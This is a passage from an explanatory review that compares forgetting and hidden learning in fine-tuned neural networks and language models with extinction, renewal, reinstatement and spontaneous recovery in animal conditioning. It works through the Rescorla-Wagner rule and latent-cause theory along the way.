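The adjusted learning rate prevented nearly all the forgetting without much slowing the model's learning of the new facts, which fits the finding that the early steps matter most. The proof's upper limit on forgetting may be far above the actual amount, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

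The learning rate in the original training matters too. Developers usually lower it toward the end, and Rofin and colleagues find that this leaves the model where the loss curves more sharply, so later fine-tuning does more damage. They use this to explain catastrophic overtraining, a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining made a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the role of curvature. Models pretrained with a method that favours flatter regions had a better balance between learning and forgetting, and the benefit did not shrink with model size.

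### Model size, spare capacity and replay

A few years earlier, researchers had reason to hope that larger models and longer pretraining would largely solve the problem. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image networks on about 14 million photographs, then trained them on two five-class tasks in turn. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. The larger networks' representations of different classes were closer to perpendicular, which should reduce interference. Size did not clearly help networks that started from random weights. Longer pretraining never made forgetting worse here, unlike in the later work on language models.

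Experiments by Marek and colleagues suggest that spare capacity accounts for part of this difference. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. They trained one small model on 20 tokens of mostly English text per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both models Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second had little room left and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

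When a model is full, new learning has to overwrite some of the old. Marek and colleagues inferred how full their models were from model size and length of training, without measuring the stored information, and most of the models had no more than 46 million weights. It is therefore unclear how close large commercial models are to being full.

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image networks on randomly labelled pictures before a real task. Small networks reused many of the same hidden units for the real task and stayed worse at it than networks trained on it from the start, even though they had mostly lost the random labels. Large networks reused fewer units and did about equally well with or without the earlier training. Early training can therefore leave a lasting trace that harms later learning but is of no use as a memory.

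Replay can prevent most forgetting if a model has capacity to spare. A language model can generate its own replay text, so the original data isn't needed. Marek and colleagues had the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generate text before it learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalizing changes to its predictions on that text almost eliminated the loss on general tests. In their small models, replay also made high learning rates safe to use. Replay supplies the corrections that were missing for the deleted grammar rules, so its success doesn't show how long hidden learning would last without them.

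### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared dozens of training runs of each kind on mathematics, science and tool-use tasks. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

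Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_y p_old(y) · ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

Suppose the task is only to say whether a handwritten digit is even, and for some image the original model answers "4" with probability 70% and "8" with probability 30%. Both are right and earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the KL divergence from the original model stays at 0. If the supervised examples always give "8" as the answer, training on them might raise the probability of "8" to 99%. The model would be no more correct than before, but the KL divergence would be 2.6.

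In a small network trained on a task of this kind, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. The weak link with weight movement does not contradict Luo and colleagues, who tied drift to the loss of representations rather than to scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the small network on supervised answers that were all correct and kept the KL divergence as low as possible. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers the model learned rather than from the algorithm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which fitting the style of correct answers can disturb old predictions. *Mechanistic origins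 of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a three-billion-weight model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

More careful supervised training can close much of the gap in retention with methods that train on a model's own answers. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated published comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, these settings lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on old tasks. In another comparison, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting. Retention therefore doesn't require training on a model's own answers, although doing so can still help. On bar-exam questions, a method that trains on the model's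 own answers gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on old tasks, while well-tuned supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

Most of the losses Joshi and colleagues measured were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense changed much less. The models may have kept knowledge they no longer used properly when writing, but the difference could also arise because the two groups of tests cover different abilities. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to separate these explanations.

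## What survives extinction in animals, and what kind of learning rule would leave it there?

Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who founded the study of conditioning, argued in the 1920s that extinction hides learned behaviour without destroying the learning. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a dog that had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome because food followed it. Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, two minutes apart, and gave no food. By the final trial, the dog produced only three drops of saliva, starting 13 seconds into the sound. When Pavlov tried the metronome again 23 minutes later, without any retraining, the dog produced six drops, starting after five seconds.

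Pavlov chose the word "extinction" because it implied no particular mechanism. The response later returned on its own, so he reasoned that extinction could not have destroyed the nerve connections behind it. Fatigue could not explain the decline either, because the glands kept producing saliva as long as food followed the sound. He concluded that extinction is an active inhibition of the response. An unrelated event, such as a person entering the room, could briefly lift this inhibition. Pavlov also found that further trials after the response had reached zero deepened the extinction and delayed recovery, so a response of zero does not show how deep the extinction is.

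### Four ways an extinguished response returns

The dog's improvement after a rest is an example of spontaneous recovery, one of four effects that *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) lists as evidence that the original learning survives. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) reports that recovery is usually partial and has only rarely been reported as complete, although Pavlov believed that well-established responses always regained their full strength. In Bouton's laboratory, the response could be as strong on the first test trial as at the end of conditioning, but it was usually weaker on the second.

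Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the setting where it was extinguished. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues gave 32 rats five pairings each of a tone and a foot shock in chamber A. The rats then heard the tone without shock 15 times a day for four days in chamber B, which looked, felt and smelled different. Half began this extinction the next day and the other half after 27 days. On the first tone of the final test, 30 of the 32 rats froze more in A than in B. In a second experiment, 29 of 32 froze more in a third chamber, where they had never received a shock, than in B. The 27-day delay made no clear difference to renewal.

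More extinction does not reliably prevent renewal. Bouton describes an experiment with eight conditioning trials and 84 extinction trials. Fear had disappeared after about 20 extinction trials but still returned in the original setting. Renewal also occurs with learned actions. Rats that had pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine went through 20 sessions without the drug in another setting. When they returned to the original setting, they pressed about as often as they had when extinction began.

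In reinstatement, the outcome alone brings back an extinguished response. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, describe a 2013 experiment in which rats received three pairings of a tone with a shock, then 24 tones without shock. A day later they received two shocks without the tone, and the day after that they feared the tone again. In Bouton's experiments, the shocks had this effect only if the rats received them in the setting where they were later tested, so fear of the setting played a part. That fear strengthened the response to an extinguished cue much more than the response to a cue that had not gone through extinction.

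Rapid reacquisition is the animal version of savings. Bouton cites a 1992 study by Napier and colleagues in which rabbits relearned to blink at an extinguished cue significantly faster than they learned to blink at a new one. In fear conditioning and taste aversion, however, relearning can be slower than the original learning, especially after many extinction trials. This can happen even when other tests show that the original learning survived. Bouton's explanation is that each new pairing of cue and outcome reminds the animal of conditioning, while other features of the situation may still remind it of extinction. In experiments that mixed paired and unpaired trials, animals responded strongly just after a pairing and weakly just after the cue alone.

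### A second meaning for the same cue

Bouton compares an extinguished cue to an ambiguous word such as "Fire!", which means something different in a cinema than in a shooting gallery. Extinction adds a second meaning, "no shock", to the cue's original meaning, "shock", and the current setting determines which one the animal retrieves.

What an animal learns about a cue during conditioning transfers easily to new settings, while what it learns during extinction stays tied to the place where it learned it. When experimenters move a conditioned animal to a new setting, it usually responds to the cue as strongly as before. If they move the animal after extinction, the response comes back.

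Bouton treats the passage of time as a gradual change of setting, which makes spontaneous recovery a form of renewal. His colleague Cody Brooks tested this by presenting a brief extra signal at various times during extinction. Repeating the signal just before the test reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal. The extinction learning was therefore still in memory when the old response returned, and the animals had failed to retrieve it.

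The account is less clear about what counts as a setting. Bouton includes the chamber, drug states, time and recent trials. Gershman and colleagues object that such theories do not specify what makes up a setting, or when an animal starts treating its situation as a new one. Without rules for this, the account can more easily explain why a response returned than predict whether it will.

### Evidence that extinction also weakens the original learning

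Extinction could add new learning and still damage the old. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, some damage is likely because extinguished responses recover only partially and extinction causes synaptic changes that resemble depotentiation, the reversal of an earlier strengthening. The synaptic evidence is more direct, because an intact memory that still competes with the extinction memory would also produce only partial recovery.

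Researchers have looked for times when the original memory is easier to erase. A 2006 study suggested that extinction within minutes of conditioning might erase it. Charles and colleagues report that the accepted view is now that immediate extinction is less durable than extinction a day later. In one comparison, responses fell faster when extinction began 10 minutes after conditioning than when it began 24 hours after, but they also recovered more.

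Other researchers tried extinction shortly after the animal had recalled the memory, reasoning that recall leaves a memory open to change until a process called reconsolidation stabilizes it again. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* describes the first such experiment, by Monfils and colleagues in 2009. Rats that had learned to fear a tone heard it once as a reminder and then, after a pause, 18 more times without shock. Fear returned after ordinary extinction but not after extinction with a reminder. According to Gershman and colleagues, the procedure works when the pause lasts between ten minutes and an hour. Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people.

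Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue* cites ten animal studies and seven human studies that reproduced it. It also cites four studies in which fear returned, but counts two of those among the replications. *Are fear memories erasable?* reports two human experiments in which fear returned whether or not a reminder came first.

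Giving a reminder before extinction may not erase the fear memory, even when the procedure works. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* reports data from rats that are more consistent with stronger extinction than with a rewritten memory, and describes the effect's reproducibility across tasks as debatable. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, the reminder did not immediately erase the fear. About three hours after extinction, rats that had received a reminder first showed no sign of having learned extinction, while rats that had gone through ordinary extinction showed little fear.

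Studies of drugs that interfere with reconsolidation have had similar difficulties. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) gave people propranolol just after a reminder and could not reproduce the reduction in fear that their laboratory had found earlier. Other features of the results made this failure hard to interpret.

Whether extinction erases a memory may also depend on age. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* concludes that most research supports the view that extinction is new learning, but that it may erase memories in some cases. Very young animals are a plausible example, for a reason explained below using latent-cause theory.

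### The Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns on each trial. Each cue i has an associative strength w_i. The input x_i is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and y is the size of the outcome, for example 1 for a shock and 0 for none. On each trial,

change in w_i = η · x_i · (y − Σ_j w_j x_j)

The sum is the animal's prediction from all the cues present, and the part in brackets is the prediction error. The associative strength of each cue present changes in proportion to this shared error, while the strengths of absent cues do not change.

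The linear model discussed earlier has the gradient (w · x − y) x. Subtracting η times this gradient from the weights gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so the animal model is the same as a linear network without a hidden layer. The original rule also allows a separate learning rate for each cue, which rescales the steps for individual weights.

When the rule is applied to a single cue, extinction exactly reverses conditioning, as shown earlier, and none of the original learning remains. Gershman and colleagues call the rule's prediction that extinction is unlearning its main weakness. But an animal always encounters a cue in some setting, and if the rule also treats that setting as a cue, some of the original learning can survive.

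### Renewal from shared weights

Suppose the cue and the settings A and B all start at 0 and have equal learning rates. In A, a shock follows the cue until the prediction reaches 1. The cue and A are always present together, so they share the increase equally and each reaches 0.5.

Extinction then takes place in B, where the prediction starts at 0.5, all of it from the cue. The outcome is now 0, so the prediction has to fall by 0.5, and the cue and B share this decrease equally.

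| Stage | Cue | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After conditioning in A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After extinction in B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The response to the cue is the sum of the associations present. In B it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so extinction looks complete. In A it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and in a new setting it is 0.25. A never-trained control would respond at 0 everywhere, because it would predict no shock in B, receive none, and so learn nothing. The rule produces renewal, with a stronger response in the original setting than in a new one, as in animals. Extinction in B overwrites half of the cue's association, and B's negative association cancels the rest there.

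The example fails to reproduce one important feature of animal behaviour. The response to the cue falls from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the cue moves to B, before extinction begins, whereas animals usually respond just as strongly after such a move. Making the settings learn more slowly than the cue corrects this but weakens renewal:

| Learning rate of settings relative to the cue | First response in B | Response in A after extinction | Response in a new setting after extinction |
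|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One tenth | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

If T is the first response in B, the later response in A is always 1 − T². The more completely the original learning transfers to B, the less of it can return. Animals show both nearly complete transfer and strong renewal, so no learning rate fits these results.

The rule also predicts no renewal when conditioning and extinction both take place in setting A, because the associative strengths of the cue and of A both return to 0. Bouton reports that animals sometimes do respond again when they move to a new setting after extinction in A, though this kind of renewal is harder to detect.

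### No recovery with time and no faster relearning

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, associations change only on trials, so the response in B stays at 0 after a day or a year, and there is no spontaneous recovery.

The rule also does not predict savings in B. The extinguished model still has a cue association of 0.25, but its prediction in B starts at 0, as a never-trained model's does, and linear models that start with the same output learn at the same speed. In A, the extinguished model would reach any target sooner, but only because its response there starts at 0.75.

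The rule does produce a kind of reinstatement. Shocks without the cue in B can raise B's own association from −0.25 to 1, which brings the response to the extinguished cue in B to 1.25. But the same shocks would raise the response to any cue in B to 1 in a model that was never trained. Most of the effect is therefore fear of the setting, and the rule does not explain why such fear strengthens the response to extinguished cues more than to others.

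### Do extinction settings become inhibitory?

In the worked example, part of the cue's association survives because B acquires a negative one. A cue or setting with a negative association is called a conditioned inhibitor, and researchers test for it in two ways. In a summation test, it should weaken the response to a different cue that has not gone through extinction. In a retardation test, it should become a signal for the outcome more slowly than a neutral cue does.

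Charles and colleagues ran a summation test after measuring renewal. They taught the rats to fear a click and then played it in the settings they had used to test renewal. The rats froze about equally to the click in each setting, so there was no sign that B was inhibitory or that A was frightening in itself. This is a serious problem for the rule. During the extinction phase of the first experiment, the rats had also spent time in A without tones or shocks, which under the rule would reduce A's association to 0. Renewal would then depend entirely on B's negative association, but the rats showed renewal with no sign that B had one.

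Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Polack, Laborda and Miller (2012), in *Extinction context as a conditioned inhibitor*, measured how much fear reduced rats' licking and found that an extinction setting could pass both tests, though in their second experiment it did so only when the extinction trials were close together. *Extinction Contexts do not work as Conditioned Inhibitors in an Appetitive Task* found no inhibition in two experiments with rats that had learned to expect a reward, even after more conditioning and extinction trials.

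The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain why spacing matters. Time spent in B between cues acts like a trial with B alone and no shock, which pulls B's negative association back towards 0. But that makes renewal even harder to explain. If these gaps count as trials throughout, conditioning leaves the cue's association at 1 and A's at 0, and enough extinction returns the cue's to 0. The response then transfers fully to B at first, but after extinction the cue has no association left to produce renewal.

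Charles and colleagues favour a different role for the setting, called negative occasion setting. On this view, B signals that this particular cue will not lead to a shock there, rather than predicting the absence of shock in general, so it does not affect the response to the click. They infer this mostly by ruling out the alternatives.

### Assigning extinction to a new cause

Latent-cause theory lets the learner keep several associations for the same cue. Gershman and colleagues assume that an animal attributes each trial to one hidden, or latent, cause in the world. Each cause k has its own association w_k between the cue and the outcome. When the cue is present,

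change in w_k = η · q_k · (r − w_k)

where r is the outcome and q_k is the probability that cause k produced the trial. With only one cause, this is almost the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With several, extinction barely changes the original association if the learner attributes the extinction trials to another cause.

The probability q_k depends on how well a cause predicts what happened and on how likely it was to be active beforehand. Gershman and colleagues assume that causes tend to persist over time:

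prior weight of an old cause = Σ 1 / (time since each trial assigned to it)

prior weight of a new cause = α

The number α sets how readily the learner infers new causes. The theory predicts that when the shocks stop, the learner at first attributes their absence to the old cause and weakens its association. As the prediction errors accumulate, a new cause becomes the better explanation, and what remains of the old association is protected from further change.

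Spontaneous recovery follows from the prior. Suppose ten conditioning trials take place one day and ten extinction trials the next, and ignore the possibility of a third cause. One hour after extinction, the conditioning cause has a prior weight of 10/25 and the extinction cause has 10/1, so the conditioning cause has a probability of 4%. That probability rises to 33% after a day and 49% after 30 days. The old response returns because the two causes become almost equally likely, although neither association has changed. The conditioning cause never becomes more likely than the extinction cause, so recovery stays incomplete. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that reports of complete recovery contradict this.

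Reinstatement and renewal have similar explanations. The shock in reinstatement is evidence that the conditioning cause is active again, as is the return in renewal to the place where that cause was active before. Drawing on earlier work, Gershman and colleagues also argue that very young animals have a low α. These animals should rarely infer a new cause, so extinction should overwrite more of their original learning.

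### Making extinction less surprising

If large prediction errors lead the learner to infer a new cause, small ones should lead it to attribute extinction trials to the old cause and weaken that cause's association. The theory uses this to explain the reminder effect. In the pause after a single reminder, the learner has time to attribute the reminder to the old cause and weaken its association. The following trials are then less surprising, so the learner attributes them to the old cause too. A simple error-correcting rule can't explain the effect this way, because under that rule the reminder is just another extinction trial.

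The 2013 study that Song and colleagues describe tested the idea more directly. Some rats still received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of the 24 extinction trials, so the shocks became steadily rarer. Their fear returned less than after ordinary extinction, both after 30 days and after two reminder shocks. The same number of shocks given increasingly often did not have this effect. The original latent-cause model could not reproduce this difference. Song and colleagues reproduced it by adding assumptions, such as that the animal settles between sessions on the single most likely assignment of trials to causes. After they adjusted the model's settings to match the data, it predicted which groups would show more fear but not how much.

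In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues instead weakened the shock gradually, from 0.8 milliamps during conditioning to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days, before removing it. Two weeks later, these rats froze less at the tone than rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. Giving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order had no such effect, nor did dropping immediately to 0.1 milliamps, so exposure to weak shocks alone does not explain the result. Changing the chamber or waiting three weeks between conditioning and the gradual reduction reversed the advantage. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the change made the rats infer a new cause after all.

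These findings support the theory's central idea, but most groups had only eight rats. In the three experiments that tested both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement without a change of setting or delay, the benefit was statistically clear on only one of the two tests. One detailed version of the theory also wrongly predicted that a change of setting or a delay would make no difference.

A learner can also protect the old association without inferring causes. In *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, Rajagopal and Polk (2024) assume that a cue's link to fear does not change when the shock is missing. Extinction strengthens a link from the setting to a separate group of neurons that oppose the fear and respond only when that cue is present. Fear returns in another setting because this link is absent there, and it recovers spontaneously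 because the link fades with time. In both this model and latent-cause theory, the old association survives because extinction mainly changes other weights, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule spreads every correction across all the cues present.

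## Which features of extinction do gradient-trained networks share, and which do they lack?

An animal and a network can show the same sign that old learning has survived, but for different reasons. A fair comparison has to establish whether networks show each sign and whether the same process produces it in both.

| Sign in animals | Closest effect in networks | Same process? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster relearning | Faster relearning of forgotten material | In part |
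| Renewal in another setting | An ability returns when the prompt changes | Possibly, if the input shows the setting |
| Reinstatement by the outcome alone | Training on some old items restores others | Probably not |
| Spontaneous recovery after a rest | None in a network with fixed weights | Nothing to compare |

### Faster relearning

Rabbits relearned an extinguished blink faster than they learned to blink at a new cue, and Plantinga and colleagues' speech models relearned German faster than other models learned it for the first time. These comparisons use different baselines. Zhou notes that studies of savings have compared relearning with the learner's own earlier progress, with learning another association, or with a learner that had never encountered the material.

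Experiments on arm movements offer a closer parallel. People learn to compensate when a machine pushes their hands off course as they reach. They lose this adjustment after practising without the push, but often regain it faster than they first learned it. Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues reproduced this sequence in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*. They trained 40 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to control a simulated arm with six muscles. The networks learned to reach against a sideways force, then trained without it for about three times as long, and then trained with it again. No input signalled whether the force was on.

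After training without the force, the networks' reaches were within 0.1 mm of their original straightness. When the force was applied again, their first reaches strayed less than when it was first applied, and they learned faster. About 80% of networks with 256 units showed these savings, but among networks with fewer than 32 units the share could fall almost to chance.

Shahbazi and colleagues traced the savings to a shift in the network's activity just before each movement. Part of this shift remained after training without the force, in a direction that hardly affected the muscles. Artificially increasing the shift made the first reaches straighter when the force returned, and reversing it reduced or abolished the advantage. An earlier study had found a similar lasting shift in the motor cortex of monkeys, so the resemblance extends to neural activity. Nobody can yet manipulate the shift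 in a living brain to test whether it causes savings there.

Shahbazi and colleagues compared each network with its own first attempt. As a control, they first trained networks against the opposite force. These networks showed no savings when then trained against the original force, so practice with just any force was not enough. But learning the opposite force could also interfere with later learning and hide a general benefit of practice, so a network trained without any force until the final test would be a useful second control. Although the networks had no context signal, they did receive information about the force through delayed feedback about the arm's position and muscles. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that familiar errors may have reactivated the earlier learning.

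In comments eLife published with the study, a reviewer objected that savings in people come mostly from deliberate strategies. When experimenters prevent these strategies, people's automatic adjustment is often weaker the second time. Shahbazi and colleagues reply that they modelled only learning without strategies or context, and do not claim that all savings in people arise this way. Their networks show that faster relearning doesn't require a strategy, but people may still relearn faster for a different reason.

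Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, found faster relearning in a model of conditioning that uses only information available at each connection, instead of gradients sent back through the network. During extinction, the network's expectation of the outcome fell almost to zero, but some of the neurons' responses remained. The network then relearned the old outcome faster at first than it learned a new one. As the expectation falls in this model, a missing outcome produces less surprise, so learning slows. Similarly, cross-entropy pushes less and less against an answer as its probability nears zero. The paper's discussion states that extinction in the model rules out faster relearning, which contradicts the paper's own result.

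### Renewal and changed prompts

Kotha and colleagues restored seemingly lost abilities by changing the prompt, much as moving a rat to a different chamber restores its fear. The same process could explain both effects if suppression depends on features present during retraining. In the Rescorla-Wagner example, part of the response returned because setting B's negative association had no effect outside B. Fine-tuning could similarly link suppression to one way of asking a question, so that asking it another way avoids the suppression.

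Luo and colleagues found no such effect when they prompted their model with deleted grammar rules, probably because of the training data. In the original grammar, each replacement was an independent random choice, so a deleted rule early in a sequence did not predict whether later replacements would use one. The retraining data contained no deleted rules. Matching its output to the rules in the prompt would therefore not have lowered the model's loss in either phase. A rat, by contrast, can use the chamber to predict whether a shock will follow the tone.

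Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, tested whether a network could learn to use the setting without being given a label for it. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns which actions bring reward, to move through a virtual T-shaped maze using only camera images. Red light marked setting A and white light marked setting B. In A, the left arm gave a large extra reward for 300 trials. The extra reward then stopped, and the agent spent 300 trials in B, then another 300 in A.

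The agent kept preferring the left arm for about 50 trials in B, then gradually stopped. Back in A, it chose that arm 59% more often than at the end of extinction, although the extra reward was still missing. The increase was 108% in the rat experiment that the simulation copied. The agent's renewal was weaker in new colours of light, and weakest in the colour least like A's.

This renewal depended on replay. The agent stored its last 5,000 experiences and trained on random samples of them, so it kept learning from rewarded trials in A while it was in B. An agent that could store only 150 experiences learned the task just as well, but its preference disappeared faster and did not return. After training in A, the higher layers of both agents' networks hardly distinguished the two settings, because the task had not required it. Only the agent with the larger memory learned to distinguish the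 settings during extinction.

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, confirmed the role of replay in a more detailed maze. An agent that stored all its experiences showed renewal even when the light in B differed only slightly from the light in A. When the lights were identical, extinction overwrote the rewarded behaviour. An agent that replayed only its last five trials learned the rewarded behaviour but showed no renewal, however different the lights were. Some of its hidden activity still distinguished A from B, so distinguishing the settings was not enough to produce renewal.

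Replay kept training these agents on the old behaviour during extinction, so their renewal isn't evidence that the weights preserved it unaided. Ordinary retraining leaves the old data out. The failure of renewal without replay also fits the linear example, where the more completely a response transfers to B, the less of it can return, because the agents' preference transferred almost completely. With replay, the network trains on both settings together and can learn a different answer for each.

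Animals may rely on a similar process. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays patterns of activity from recent experience. In the rat experiment, a drug that alters how hippocampal connections change reduced the increase from 108% to 45%. Walther and colleagues propose that the hippocampus supports renewal through its memory of past episodes, not by representing the setting. If they are right, animals preserve extinguished learning partly through a process that ordinary retraining lacks.

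### Reinstatement and training on other items

In reinstatement, a few shocks without the tone can revive a rat's extinguished fear of the tone. The closest result in networks is that retraining on some old items restores others, as with Hinton and Plaut's random pairs. Neither procedure repeats the association that returns, but the causes probably differ. Old items recover together in a network because they share weights. A shock is half of the extinguished association, and it may revive the fear by making the setting frightening again or by indicating that the original conditions have returned.

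A closer equivalent of reinstatement would be to train a network on the old answer alone, paired with an unrelated question. This would make the answer more likely for many questions, even in a never-trained control, so the test would be whether the answer to the forgotten question recovered more in the retrained network than in the control. In the model of Palit and colleagues, training on new facts with answers from the suppressed half should produce reinstatement, because it would reverse the shared shift that hides the old facts.

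### Why an idle network does not recover

A network with fixed weights will compute the same outputs from the same input a year later, so it has no counterpart to spontaneous recovery. The old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments returned because training continued. If training had stopped at the lowest point, they would have stayed hidden.

Networks lack spontaneous recovery because of how people usually build them, and a different design could show it. Explanations of spontaneous recovery in animals rely on something that changes with time, such as the setting or the strength of an inhibitory link. Hinton and Plaut's fast weights decay toward zero, so if a network used only these weights to suppress an answer, the answer would gradually return. A network that received the date as part of its input could also show recovery, as a form of renewal.

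Some animals don't show spontaneous recovery either. The sea slug *Hermissenda* normally moves towards light, but does so more slowly after experimenters pair light with rotation. In *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, extinction 15 minutes after this training returned the slugs' speed to that of controls. The slowing did not come back in tests up to 72 hours after training, which suggests that extinction had severely weakened or perhaps erased the memory. In rats, extinction soon after conditioning tends to be less durable, so the short delay doesn't obviously explain the lack of recovery. A relearning test might still reveal a trace of the memory.

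### Extinction within a prompt

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, looked for extinction and recovery in learning that doesn't change a model's weights. A language model can pick up an association from its prompt and use it later in the same prompt. It does this through attention, which relates each item to earlier ones. In a simpler form called linear attention, a matrix S stores the associations. One design, DeltaNet, updates this matrix after each item:

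S_new = S_old + β kᵀ(v − k S_old)

Here k is the cue, v is what followed it, and β is the step size. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, or delta rule, extended to several outcomes at once. But the matrix lasts only for a single prompt, so Qiao's results are not evidence of what happens when training changes the weights.

If the cue appears without its outcome, v is zero, so each trial multiplies the response to a cue of length 1 by 1 − β. With β = 0.3, for example, ten trials leave about 3% of the response. In Qiao's simulations, extinction removed 97% of the response under the delta rule and 96% in trained models with one layer. It removed none of the response under a rule that only adds associations without correcting errors.

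The delta rule produced almost no savings. After extinction, one new pairing produced a response only 1.06 times as strong as one pairing did for a new cue. The 3% of the response left after extinction is enough to account for this, because one pairing at a learning rate of 0.3 raises a response from 0 to 0.30, or from 0.03 to 0.32. This agrees with the earlier result that linear models with the same outputs learn at the same speed.

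Qiao also proved that the response cannot recover if all later cues are at right angles to the extinguished one, because each update then changes only a part of the matrix that the old cue does not use. The proof covers a single matrix, so Qiao tested trained models with one or two layers as well. Two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to regain 8.11% of the response, but this fell to 0.29% when Qiao added a control cue that had not appeared in the prompt and kept the test within the range of positions used in training.

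Even in this experiment, the delay consisted of more items in the prompt, not idle time. The match with the Rescorla-Wagner rule also holds only for linear attention. Softmax attention, the standard form, has no exact equivalent among the classical learning rules.

### Shared weights and missing settings

In several models of animal extinction, the new learning happens largely outside the connections that hold the original fear. *Context-Dependent Encoding of Fear and Extinction Memories in a Large-Scale Network Model* simulates part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The simulated network develops separate groups of fear neurons and extinction neurons, and input about the setting determines which group is more active. When the network lost this input before extinction, no extinction neurons emerged and the fear neurons remained active. When it lost the input after extinction,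 both groups were active at once.

Ordinary networks have no units reserved for opposing old answers. Gradient descent changes whichever shared weights reduce the current error, including those that support the old learning. In Kappel and Cheng's agent, about a third of the units in the first hidden layer responded only to the setting. Over 20 runs, only four such units appeared in the second layer, and none in the third or fourth. Most units in these higher layers responded to the setting in combination with the agent's position or direction. Only about 6% of the units that responded to particular places did so in both settings, which shows some separation, but the agent had replayed experiences from both while learning.

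Old learning can survive in this way only if the input distinguishes the settings, as *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* shows for the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An animal always sees, smells and feels its surroundings, but a language model receives only text. Fine-tuning text may have a recognizable style or subject, but it doesn't necessarily indicate where the old answers still apply.

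### Retraining is rarely extinction

Extinction presents the old cue again, whereas much retraining uses only new inputs. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning about one cue does not weaken what was learned about an unrelated cue that is absent. Catastrophic forgetting therefore often begins with interference from new learning that extinction experiments are not designed to study.

Even when the old question stays the same, a language model cannot learn that no answer follows. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so making the old answer less likely makes something else more likely, such as a new answer, a refusal or the end of the text. Retraining is therefore closer to counterconditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a feared cue with something pleasant, than to extinction.

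In Rajagopal and Polk's model of fear, *ConFER* (2024), extinction works only through the setting, while counterconditioning also gives the cue itself a new association. The model therefore predicts less renewal after counterconditioning than after extinction, with a slight difference in the original setting and a clearer one in a new setting. If this prediction also applied to language models, replacing an old answer would suppress it across a wider range of prompts than the extinction analogy suggests.

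Networks also differ from animals in when they can lose hidden learning. Noise and weight decay slowly destroyed it in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, but both act only during training, so storing a network for a month does no damage. Animals' memories can change between experimental trials, although waiting 27 days before extinction made no clear difference to renewal in rats.

### Very long extinction and very long fine-tuning

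Extinguished learning in animals might seem to last longer than hidden learning in networks. In one study, fear returned even after 84 extinction trials, whereas Luo and colleagues' model eventually lost its representation of the deleted rules.

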